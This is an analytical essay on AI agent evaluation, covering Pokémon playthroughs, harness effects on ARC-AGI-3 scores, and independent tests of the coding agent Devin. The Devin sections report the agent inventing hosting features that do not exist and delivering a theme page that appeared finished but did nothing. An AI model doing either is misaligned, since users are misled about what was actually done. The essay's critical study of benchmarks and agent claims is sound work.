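| Best entry that used a language model throughout | 1 hour 29 minutes |
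| Gemini 3 Flash in the organisers' harness | about 2 hours 24 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the organisers' harness | 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes |

Heatz beat the average human, but small neural networks, not a language model, chose the buttons during its run. A language model had split the route into smaller goals and written a script for each. The team then trained the networks to imitate the scripts and improved them by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. Six of the 22 teams with valid entries finished the route.

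Without a harness, the leading models of the time completed practically none of the game. They also did badly in Claude Code and similar programming harnesses, where they lost track of how far they had got. Karten and colleagues conclude that the models needed a harness to make any progress. This makes the April 2025 comparison look even weaker, since a difference in harness could decide whether a model progressed at all.

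The shared harness makes the comparison between models fairer, though the ranking by time still depends on speed as well as skill. Gemini 3 Flash finished sooner than the larger Gemini 3 Pro but needed more actions. Claude's times on a short stretch of the game differ by a factor of more than three between runs of the same model in the same harness, which suggests we can learn little from one playthrough.

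In the other half of the competition, agents fought Pokémon battles against each other, and programs that used reinforcement learning or search beat the language models. Karten and colleagues also compared the battle scores of 16 language models with their scores on 49 standard benchmarks, and describe battling as nearly unrelated to what those benchmarks measure. That seems a bit strong, since the average correlation was 0.45 and the highest was 0.77. In *Lmgame Bench*, Lanxiang Hu, Huo and colleagues found that eight models' scores on other games, including Tetris and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, correlated highly with their scores on mathematics and coding benchmarks, so the strength of the correlation probably depends on the game.

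### Finishing the game with less help

OpenAI's GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps in 2025. The first Claude model to finish it was Opus 4.7, in May 2026, on Hershey's stream. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had spent months stuck in Victory Road, the last cave before the final champions. To get through the cave, the player has to push boulders onto switches in the floor, and Opus 4.7 recognised these switches.

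Hershey had also changed the harness. The model could now zoom in on parts of the screen, keep screenshots for reference, and send more button presses in one step. Over time he had also removed some features, including the critic and some visual hints. People who followed the stream doubted that the new tools were decisive, because Opus 4.7 could see the switches without zooming. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have run the older models in the new harness to check. The extra button presses per step also make Opus 4.7's step count hard to compare with earlier ones.

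In June 2026 Anthropic made the much stronger claim that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, from raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the state of the game. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has since done the same.

This removes most of the old objection, because the model has to find its own way with such a harness. Anthropic illustrated the claim with a time-lapse video under a minute long. Qingze Hu points out in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026) that Anthropic did not publish the harness, the number of steps, the cost or the number of attempts.

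### Qingze Hu's replication

Hu, who had already built a small Pokémon harness, decided to test the claim. He first looked at nine well-known open-source harnesses and found that just one gave the model only screenshots. Some that advertised play from the screen alone also read coordinates from the game's memory.

Hu's own harness has about 800 lines of code. On every turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and the text of its notes, and a check in the program stopped the run if the message contained anything else. The model had two tools, one for pressing buttons and one for rewriting its notes. Every 20 turns, the harness replaced the history with a summary the model had written. The game kept running while the model was thinking. Hu made only one attempt.

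He instructed the model to rely only on the screen and its notes, not on what it remembered about Pokémon games. He used a Chinese fan translation of FireRed because it was the copy he had.

On 13 July 2026, Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. The full run, which Hu had limited to 2,000 turns, took 6 hours and 45 minutes and cost $73.50. By the end, the model had beaten four more trainers on the road to the next town. Hu published the code, the log and every frame.

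This is good evidence for the first part of Anthropic's claim. Someone with no stake in the claim built a harness at least as bare as the one Anthropic described, and the model made steady progress using it.

Hu also writes that the model is capable of finishing the game from there and lacks only the budget, which he estimates at tens of thousands of turns and a few thousand dollars. His run doesn't establish this, because a model that copes with the early game can still get stuck near the end. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road without much trouble and then stayed there for months. The evidence that Fable 5 can finish the game is still Anthropic's own run.

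### The parcel in the notes

Hu was ready to publish a simple success story when he read through the model's reasoning. At turn 78, just after choosing its first Pokémon, Fable 5 planned in its notes to beat the rival, go north to Viridian City, get "Oak's Parcel" at the shop, and deliver it to Professor Oak. The game had not yet mentioned a parcel, and a shop clerk did not hand it over until turn 219.

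The notes also included a prediction of which Pokémon the rival would choose. Although the screen was in Chinese, the place names in the log were in English, and "Viridian" appeared 304 times. Later the model recognised a minor trainer from his opening line and tried to recall his team.

Hu acknowledges that a model's account of its own reasoning may not describe what happens inside it. But the evidence from the parcel does not depend on that account, because the name was in the notes before it appeared on the screen and so must have come from training. FireRed is a remake of a game from the 1990s, and the internet has many guides to both.

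The instruction to ignore remembered knowledge didn't prevent this. Hu argues that no instruction could, because a model needs some prior knowledge even to recognise a dialogue box. Anthropic's statement is still true, because it was about what the harness supplied, but it doesn't mean that the model found its way through an unfamiliar world by looking at it.

A third run, described in *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only*, gave a similar result. In August, Hu had Fable 5 play Pokémon Sapphire, which is set in a different region. The model again wrote down events before they happened, including a robbery and a boat journey that come after the first badge. It also called the game Ruby, the sister version, throughout. It won the first badge at around turn 1,110, much sooner than in FireRed. Hu credits two changes to his harness, which gave the model more freedom in its notes and dropped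 the advice to press only a few buttons at a time, but this is a guess because he had also changed the game.

### A game without guides

If the model was following remembered guides, it should do worse in a game that has none. For *The Brave Wanderer* (2026), Hu chose Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, a fan-made game from January 2026 in which the player joins the criminals of the original story. He believes the game is practically absent from the model's training data. He kept the limit of 2,000 turns.

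| | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | First badge and part of the next route | Middle of the first mission |
| Time a human would need for this | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Running time | 6 hours 45 minutes | 8 hours 43 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Text the model produced, in tokens | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Uses of the word "blocked" in its own text | 264 | 905 |
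| Repeated conversations noted in the log | 6 | 34 |

The model got about a third as far and wrote 80% more. It mainly had trouble finding its way around. At turn 456 it stood in front of a building that looked like a Pokémon Center, where players heal their team, and walked on. More than a thousand turns later, a quest required it to go to the Pokémon Center on that island, but it went back to the base where it had started. Near the end of the run, its notes still contained guesses about where the building might be.

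The model did other things quite well. After losing a battle against another recruit, it wrote a plan for a rematch, trained its team and won. It worked out that it could cross light blue water but not dark blue water, and it kept a list of dead ends.

Hu treats the threefold difference as a rough measure of how much remembered guides help, but he admits that this isn't a clean experiment. The new game begins in a warehouse maze that is much harder than FireRed's opening village, so a model with no memory of either game might also have been slower there. The human playing times are his own estimates. Even in the new game, the model could draw on its knowledge of Pokémon's general rules, and it remembered that the warehouse, which also appears in FireRed, has doors with passwords.

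Hu's other comparison is weaker. In Pokémon Crystal, the same model failed three times to get past one of the first routes, over 763 turns in total. Hu attributes this to the model's vaguer memory of that game. Guides to Crystal are easy to find online too, though, and the model had the right destination in its notes but couldn't find a way past the ledges.

Each of these games had one main run, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's results in the PokéAgent Challenge show that one model's times can differ by a factor of three. That is as large as the gap between FireRed and the fan-made game. We can't use Hu's numbers to estimate what it usually takes to get a badge, how often Fable 5 would get one, or how much its memory helps. But a single case, such as the parcel, is enough to show that the model used knowledge from outside the game, and anyone can check it in the published log.

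### What memory explains

The model could recall from guides where to go next, whom to talk to and which items it would need. This saves a lot of searching in a game that sends the player back and forth between towns, and it probably helped every model that has finished one of the older Pokémon games.

Training on game guides doesn't explain the progress since 2025, because earlier models were trained on them too. The three models in *Research Notes* had all learned that Professor Oak appears in the grass north of the first town, yet they often mistook his assistant for him and spent hundreds of actions trying to make the story continue. A model also has to see where it is, move through doors and around obstacles, use the menus, win battles and keep usable notes over thousands of turns. Fable 5 did all of this in FireRed with far less help than its predecessors had. Newer models may also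 remember the guides more precisely, so some of the improvement could come from memory.

Memory can also mislead a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro looked for tea, an item that players need in the remakes but that does not exist in Pokémon Blue. *Orak* reports that o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, kept walking down, apparently because it assumed the exit was there, and scored zero.

Lanxiang Hu and colleagues found a better way to measure the effect of memorisation, using Ace Attorney, a courtroom game played through text. Models whose output more closely resembled the game's script did better, which suggested that they had memorised it. When the researchers replaced the names, rewrote the background and prompted the models to reason, that correlation dropped.

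Qingze Hu plans to do something similar for Pokémon with a version of FireRed that has the same graphics and rules but a rearranged map. A model that relies on its memory of guides would go to the wrong places, while one that can navigate by sight should recover. Several runs on each map would give a much better estimate of how much memory contributes than the comparison with Team Rocket Edition, because the original and Hu's version would differ only in the map.

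## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores

A model cannot recall a guide to a game that nobody has written about. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds AI benchmarks, applied this idea on a larger scale in ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games released in March 2026. Its own studio designed the games to differ from existing video games and from one another. The leading models scored below 1% at first. In September one of them scored 99.9%, but the same model scored 62.7% in a different harness.

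### Games without instructions

The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. In one game, the agent has to discover that one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint, and that the aim is to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine the rules the agent has learned. The game pauses until the agent moves, so a slow model is not at a disadvantage, unlike in the PokéAgent Challenge.

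The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how the games were chosen. They contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, so knowledge of a language or culture should not help. The foundation recruited 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games, with ten people on each, and kept only games that at least two of them finished on their first attempt. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, though any one person may fail many of them.

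Anyone can play 25 of the games online. ARC Prize uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models. It has to send these games to the companies' servers, so it requires the companies to agree not to keep the data. It reserves the last 55 for an annual competition.

ARC Prize had reason to hide most of the games, because material from its earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, had evidently been in the training data of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Those benchmarks consist of static puzzles in which numbers stand for colours. When ARC Prize tested the model on ARC-AGI-2, its reasoning matched the numbers to the right colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither the benchmark nor which number stood for which colour. ARC Prize therefore made the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones.

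### How the score works

The score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it by their number of actions and takes the one in the middle as the human baseline. If the baseline is h actions and the agent took a actions, the level score is

S = (min(1.15, h/a))²

and a level that the agent does not finish scores zero. The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. It cannot exceed the finished levels' share of the total weight, so brilliant play on a few levels cannot make up for missing the rest. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

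Suppose a game has five levels, and an agent finishes three of them:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 200, not finished | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | not reached | 0 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 2.25 and the weights to 15, so the game score is 15%. (The limit for three finished levels is 6/15, or 40%, and has no effect here.)

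The squaring penalises agents that try everything until something works. An agent that finished every level of every game but always took twice as many actions as the baseline would score 25%. A score of 30% therefore does not necessarily mean that an agent solved 30% of the games.

The agent in the example stopped at 200 actions on level 4 because ARC Prize ends a run when an agent uses five times the human number of actions on a level. The cutoff saves money, and ARC Prize considers its effect on scores negligible, since a level finished that slowly would earn at most 4% of its credit. But the agent also loses its chance at the later levels, which carry the most weight, so an agent that was slow to understand a game and efficient afterwards could lose much more.

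The human baseline is 100% by definition, but it counts only people who finished a level. Many did not, so the baseline overstates how well people did. OpenAI later estimated from the published records that the average tester would have scored 48%.

### Scores near zero

At the launch in March, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the semi-private games, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok-4.20 0.10%. All four ran in ARC Prize's official harness, which provided no tools and gave every model the same five-sentence prompt. The prompt told the model that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and that its whole reply would be carried over to the next turn.

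ARC Prize already knew that another harness could change the result dramatically. Researchers at Duke University had built one while working with three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on the rest of the public set. In a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. In another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without it.

ARC Prize concluded that the format did not hold the model back, because the model could evidently see the games and use the controls well enough. It also argued that harnesses designed around known games are not a useful way to measure general intelligence, because they may not help at all with unknown games.

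The second conclusion goes further than the example supports. TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers had worked with, so their harness helped with at least one new game. The harness did not supply a strategy for TR87. Its main feature aided memory by letting the model write code to search the record of its past moves.

In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* tried to explain the low scores of two newer models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The foundation reviewed 160 replays and records of the models' reasoning, using AI tools for a first pass and checking the findings by hand. It attributed the failures to the models, which noticed what a key did but could not turn it into a general rule, mistook the games for Tetris or Frogger, and beat a level without learning from it. GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but kept considering others.

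OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on 9 July. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the figure "scandalous" for a model so good at mathematics and programming. Two weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 took the record with 30.2%. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), there was time to test it at only one level of reasoning effort, which was not the highest.

### What OpenAI found in the harness

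OpenAI's staff were puzzled that a model which had finished Pokémon FireRed did so badly at simple puzzle games. They read some of its attempts and noticed that it spent a long time on each action and made little progress. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) traces much of the problem to two features of the official harness.

Sol, like other current models, works through a problem in hidden text before it replies. The harness deleted this text after every action. On the next turn, Sol could still see its past moves and the short notes in its replies, but not the plans and deductions behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each move.

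The harness also removed the oldest messages once the conversation was longer than 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the model could never see more than about 42 pictures at once. ARC Prize's report mentions a level that takes people about 50 actions. On a level like that, the harness would remove the earliest pictures before the agent finished.

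OpenAI reran the public games with two settings changed in its API, the interface that lets other software use its models. One setting, retained reasoning, keeps the model's hidden reasoning from turn to turn. The other, compaction, summarises a conversation that gets too long instead of cutting off the start. OpenAI uses both in its own products, ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

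The comparison is informative because the same model played the same 25 games both times. OpenAI ran the second test itself and had an interest in the result, but any customer can repeat the test with the same settings. The official score understated what Sol could do, but Sol still had real trouble with the games, since its 38.3% on the second test was below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

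The finding also casts some doubt on ARC Prize's explanation from May. A model that loses its reasoning after every move is likely to reopen questions it has already settled, which is much of what ARC Prize saw in GPT-5.5. It is hard to know how much of that behaviour came from the harness. ARC Prize also used a special setup for those GPT-5.5 records to get the model to describe its thinking more openly.

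The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's new score of 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. But Sol's score came from the public games, while Opus 5's came from the hidden ones. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones, so comparing 38.3% with 30.2% cannot show which model was better.

### The case for a common harness

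ARC Prize had given its reasons for a minimal harness in the technical report. People who know the games can build their knowledge into a harness, so the score partly measures their intelligence instead of the model's. To show this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves. A common harness also puts every company's model under the same conditions. Finally, ARC Prize wanted models to start like a person who walks into the testing centre without having heard of the games, and it argued that a truly general AI would not need special help either.

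These are good reasons to exclude help that someone has tailored to the games. They apply less well to retained reasoning, which is not specific to ARC-AGI-3. The people in the testing centre could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier. An identical harness also doesn't guarantee equal conditions, because it may remove something that one company's models rely on more than another's. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had.

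François Chollet, who designed the benchmark and co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder, he allowed general settings that every customer can use, but still ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He conceded that using different settings for different companies might make comparisons less equal, but thought this tolerable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

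The April report had already predicted that the most general ideas from harness research would end up inside the companies' own systems, as had happened with chain-of-thought, the technique of having a model write out its steps before answering. Once a memory feature is part of the product, it is harder to say that a test without it measures the model itself.

The minimal harness still has some merit. The model may keep any notes it needs in its reply, and choosing what to write down is a useful skill. Anyone can read those notes afterwards, while retained reasoning stays hidden even from ARC Prize.

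### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways on the semi-private games and decided to publish both kinds of score from then on. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the model's developer designed for it, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six levels of reasoning effort (costs are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars):

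| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

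Astra scored higher with the adapter at its lowest reasoning effort than without the adapter at its highest, and it cost less with the adapter in every row. Reasoning effort made a large difference to the score in the Standard harness but very little with the adapter. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the small differences in the adapter column may be due to chance.

One odd result in the Standard column is that Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning. Perhaps a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its reply, which the harness keeps. This guess would fit OpenAI's account of what went wrong with Sol.

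Astra kept very compact notes in the Standard harness. It invented a shorthand for objects, coordinates and planned moves, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for changes to two coloured mechanisms. These notes worked well enough for Astra to raise the record from 30.2% to 62.7%, but it evidently still lost a good deal of information between turns.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. It now says that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. People are still much cheaper. The best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

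Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the first score used the Provider Adapter and the second the Standard harness, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement over Sol. Astra needed the adapter to get close to 100%, but TNW's headline gives the harness too much credit, because Sol had scored only 38.3% on the public games with the same two memory features.

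### The scores in November 2026

By November, models from three companies had scores close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per entry without naming the harness, although ARC Prize promises in its testing policy to label each result clearly. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports scores by harness for some of the models, making it possible to match most of the top scores in *Results* to a harness. The table includes one model from October for which both scores are known.

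| Model | Date listed | Score on the results page | Harness for that score | Score in the Standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 100.00% | Provider Adapter | 70.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 99.09% | Unlabelled, probably Provider Adapter | No figure found |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 97.72% | Probably Provider Adapter | 81.2% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 2.55% | Unlabelled | No figure found |
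| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 97.46% | Provider Adapter | 49.8% |

Fable 5.2's score probably came from the adapter, since its Standard score is much lower. The only clue to whether Gemini 4 Carbon's score did too is that the closely related Argon scored similarly with the adapter.

The choice of harness changes the ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead of Fable 5.2 on the results page, but Fable leads by almost eleven points in the Standard harness. The top models' adapter scores are now so close that they hardly distinguish the models. Standard harness scores still do, though they may mainly measure how well each model takes notes.

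### Hidden games and public games

Other developers have announced scores near 100% with older models. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for building agents, reported 99.95% with Claude Opus 5 in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. Its harness saved every board to a log file, and the model could search the log and write scripts to analyse it. Opus 5 wrote 734 of these scripts over 25 games.

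Strands Agents compares this with the 30.16% Opus 5 scored in ARC Prize's test, and concludes that a great deal of intelligence goes unused without a harness. But Strands Agents' 25 games match the number of public games, while ARC Prize's score is for the 55 hidden ones. The tests therefore differ in the games as well as the harness, so the 70-point gap does not measure how much the harness contributed.

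Near-perfect scores on the public games are common. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists entries with 100.0%, 99.9% and 99.0%, all from July 2026 and reported by their developers. ARC Prize warns that it cannot confirm such scores. The list also includes a 95.3% from ARC Prize itself, for a harness that it built with as much human intelligence as it could.

How a developer runs the test can also raise the score. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, first ran Claude Opus 4.8 on every game. They then used Claude Fable 5 to replay the games where Opus had scored below 80, and kept the better result for each. They disclose this rule and label their score unverified. But the 99% combines results from two models and includes second attempts at the hard games, while ARC Prize's official tests allow only one run per model.

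ARC Prize has contradicted itself on whether the public games are easier. The technical report describes them as easier than the hidden games for both people and AI, but the later testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set. Sol's two scores in the official harness are consistent with the report, but that is only one model. The more important difference is that a developer can study the public games, adjust the harness and try again.

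A score verified by ARC Prize is stronger evidence. ARC Prize runs the model itself on games that the developer should not have seen, with no extra tools unless it declares them, and publishes replays. It accepts donations from AI companies, but it names the donors and gives them no say in the tests. The semi-private games could still leak, because they pass through the companies' servers at every test.

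The self-reported scores may still point in the right direction. Strands Agents published its code, and Astra's results on hidden games confirm that better memory can raise a score a lot. The annual competition is also evidence about purpose-built harnesses, because it uses the fully private games. According to Faisal, the team Tufa Labs won it in December with 72.56%.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's provisional leaderboard. It ran an open model on a single graphics processor for at most nine hours, without internet access. The agent tested its ideas in short series of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts. The competitors designed their systems for this benchmark, so their scores do not measure general intelligence. The scores do show that such a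 harness can work well on games its designers have never seen, which ARC Prize had doubted in April.

### What a near-perfect score does not show

TNW reports that OpenAI used the 99.9% score to declare that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

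ARC Prize's reason is that the test is narrow. All the games have the same format, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Each game has a fixed goal, even if the player has to discover it. The real world is more complex, and its problems are often open-ended. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a model to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

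## Devin, the announced AI software engineer

The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed goals, and a program can check whether a player has reached them. The goals of paid work are often vaguer, and a person usually has to decide whether the result is good enough. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced its agent Devin on X as "the first AI software engineer" and wrote that it "has even completed real jobs on Upwork", a marketplace for freelancers (Cognition, 2024).

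Devin works on its own computer in the cloud, with a command line, a code editor and a web browser. A user describes a task in a chat, and Devin plans the work and carries it out, sometimes over many hours. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu (2024), wrote that Devin could handle "complex engineering tasks requiring thousands of decisions". His evidence was a benchmark score and a series of short videos. Outsiders could try Devin only if Cognition admitted them from a waiting list.

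### One issue in seven

Devin scored 13.86% on the full SWE-bench, the larger set of issues from which SWE-bench Verified was drawn. The best earlier system had resolved 1.96% of these issues, or 4.80% when given the files to edit. According to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), Devin attempted a random quarter of the benchmark, 570 of 2,294 issues, with up to 45 minutes for each, and resolved 79. A random sample of that size estimates the rate to within about three percentage points, so using a subset did little harm.

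Devin's lead over earlier systems is harder to interpret. The earlier systems were language models that wrote a fix from the files they were given, while Devin could run its code, see the errors and try again. Cognition acknowledges that neither of the older figures is strictly comparable. The Decoder noted at the time that the comparison left out newer models such as Claude 3 and GPT-4 Turbo.

Still, Cognition published Devin's code changes, hid the later history of each project so that Devin couldn't copy the real fix, and checked the successful runs by hand for copying from the web. The score was the best-supported claim in the announcement and also the most modest, since Devin failed on about six issues out of seven.

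### The Upwork video

In one of the videos, Devin takes on an Upwork job involving a computer vision model that detects road damage. It writes and debugs code, runs the model and compiles a report. In April 2024, a software engineer with 35 years of experience who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs published a critical analysis of the video. He could check the video without access to Devin by comparing it with the client's post and the public code repository the client wanted to use.

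80 Level's *“First AI Software Engineer” Creators Are Accused of Lying* quotes the post. The client wanted to run the models in the repository and asked for "detailed instructions on how to do it in an EC2 instance in AWS", a server rented from Amazon. Cognition gave Devin only the post's first sentence, about running the models, and told it to "figure it out", so the prompt left out the request for instructions.

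Devin did not produce the instructions. *Can Devin ai actually replace web developers?* (2024) lists what Internet of Bugs thought they should contain, including which kind of server to rent, how to install or update the four-year-old software, and how to get the data onto the server and the results off it. He also said that a human developer would have discussed the job with the client first, and that working out what a client needs is the hardest and slowest part of the work.

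At least one of the files Devin corrected wasn't in the client's repository. Devin had written the file itself, including the errors, though viewers could easily have thought it was repairing the client's repository. Internet of Bugs got the same results in about 30 minutes by setting up a suitable server and running two commands, while Devin took many hours.

The time comparison is unfair, since he was an expert who had already watched the video, and a slow agent can be useful if nobody has to wait for it. Much of Devin's work was unnecessary, which is more damaging because the long series of fixes made the job look difficult.

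The search box in the video shows that Cognition had also searched Upwork for "road damage", so it did not pick the job at random. Choosing a job this way is normal in advertising, but one chosen job is very little evidence of Devin's success rate.

Internet of Bugs granted that Devin "can do some impressive things", and getting old machine-learning code to run is often tedious for people too. He objected that Cognition had said Devin completed paid jobs, when the video doesn't show Devin completing this one or being paid for it. The video also doesn't show that Devin couldn't do the job, since Cognition left out the important half of the request.

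### A month at Answer.AI

Cognition opened Devin to all paying customers in December 2024. Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025), in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, describe how their team at Answer.AI, an AI company, gave it 20 tasks from their own work. Their appendix lists every task, which makes it possible to count the results by type:

| Type of task | Successes | Failures | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
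| Create a new project | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Do research | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analyse existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Modify an existing project | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| All 20 tasks | 3 | 14 | 3 |

Devin did very well on the first task, copying data from Notion, a note-taking program, into a Google spreadsheet and guiding the user through the menus where he had to set up access. Another team member used his phone to have Devin build a tracker for the past positions of Jupiter and Saturn. The third success was a set of research notes on building a chatbot. Some of the code in them was wrong, but the user had only wanted a general idea.

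In one failure, a team member asked for a small example of a colour theme for a website, and Devin returned a page that seemed fine. When he tried to change the theme, he found that the theme did nothing and the colours were the defaults. In another, Devin was supposed to add a feature that compares a user's input with values in a database. A team member spent several hours trying to get Devin's version to work, then gave up and wrote the feature himself in about 90 minutes.

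Devin also had trouble recognising when a task was impossible. The team asked it to put several applications into a single deployment on the hosting service Railway, which Railway doesn't allow. Devin spent more than a day on this and invented features that Railway doesn't have. The team counted the result as inconclusive because the request was flawed.

Husain and his colleagues were especially bothered that they couldn't predict which tasks would work. An agent that succeeds 15% of the time can still save a lot of effort if its users know which tasks to give it. All three successes came from the 11 tasks in the table's first two rows, and none from the nine that involved existing code. This may reflect a real pattern, but the test is too small to show it, because three successes placed at random among the 20 tasks would all land in the first two rows about one time in seven.

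### What three successes in twenty can support

A small sample leaves a wide range of possible success rates. One standard way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval. If p is the observed share of successes, n the number of tasks, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.15 and n = 20, the interval is about 5% to 36%. The result would be unsurprising for an agent that completes between one and three in ten such tasks, but very surprising for one that completes most of them. Even if all three inconclusive tasks had been successes, the interval would be about 15% to 52%.

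The formula assumes that the tasks are independent and that the testers chose them without regard to the results, but neither is quite true here. Three of the failures had the same cause: Devin could not handle nbdev, a programming tool that the team relies on. Devin might have done better at a company that doesn't use nbdev. On the other hand, the first two successes came before the systematic testing and encouraged the team to go on with it. Devin succeeded at only one of the other 18 tasks.

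Cognition's *A review of OpenAI’s o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* (2024), published a few months earlier, reported a much higher score of 74.2% on the company's internal benchmark for the version of Devin that customers used. This doesn't contradict Answer.AI's result, because the two numbers measure different things. On Cognition's benchmark, AI evaluators scored each result from 0 to 1 against a list of criteria, so partly finished work could earn credit. Cognition had also trained Devin on other tasks from the same benchmark, though not on the ones in the test. Customers want to know how often Devin finishes a job that nobody has prepared for it, and Answer.AI's number is closer to measuring that.

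### A subscriber who changed his mind

An engineer at Liquid AI, another AI company, reports a similar experience in *Testing Devin* (2024). He gave Devin ten tasks on the company's chat application, at a total cost of $212. Devin fully succeeded at one, the simplest, and produced a usable draft for another, which he finished himself. On the other eight it either failed to produce working code or didn't solve the problem, even after several rounds of corrections. One success in ten gives an interval of about 2% to 40% for the success rate, so the result is compatible with Answer.AI's but adds little precision.

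Despite his disappointment, the company kept its subscription. Four months later, in *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), the same engineer compared using Devin to having three to five interns. He was also paying $500 a month for a second subscription for his personal projects. He had learned to expect that Devin would do 30–50% of a task and he would finish the rest. When he wasn't sure how to build a feature, he had two or three copies of Devin try different approaches and continued with the best one.

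His opinion of Devin's limits had hardly changed. He still found that it failed when tasks became slightly more complex, and it couldn't add a common tool called Storybook to a nearly empty project. What changed was mainly how he used it. An agent that rarely finishes a task alone may still be worth paying for if an engineer is there to take over, so the bad test results and the renewed subscription are consistent. (Cognition may also have improved Devin in the meantime, and he gives no measurements of the time he saved.)

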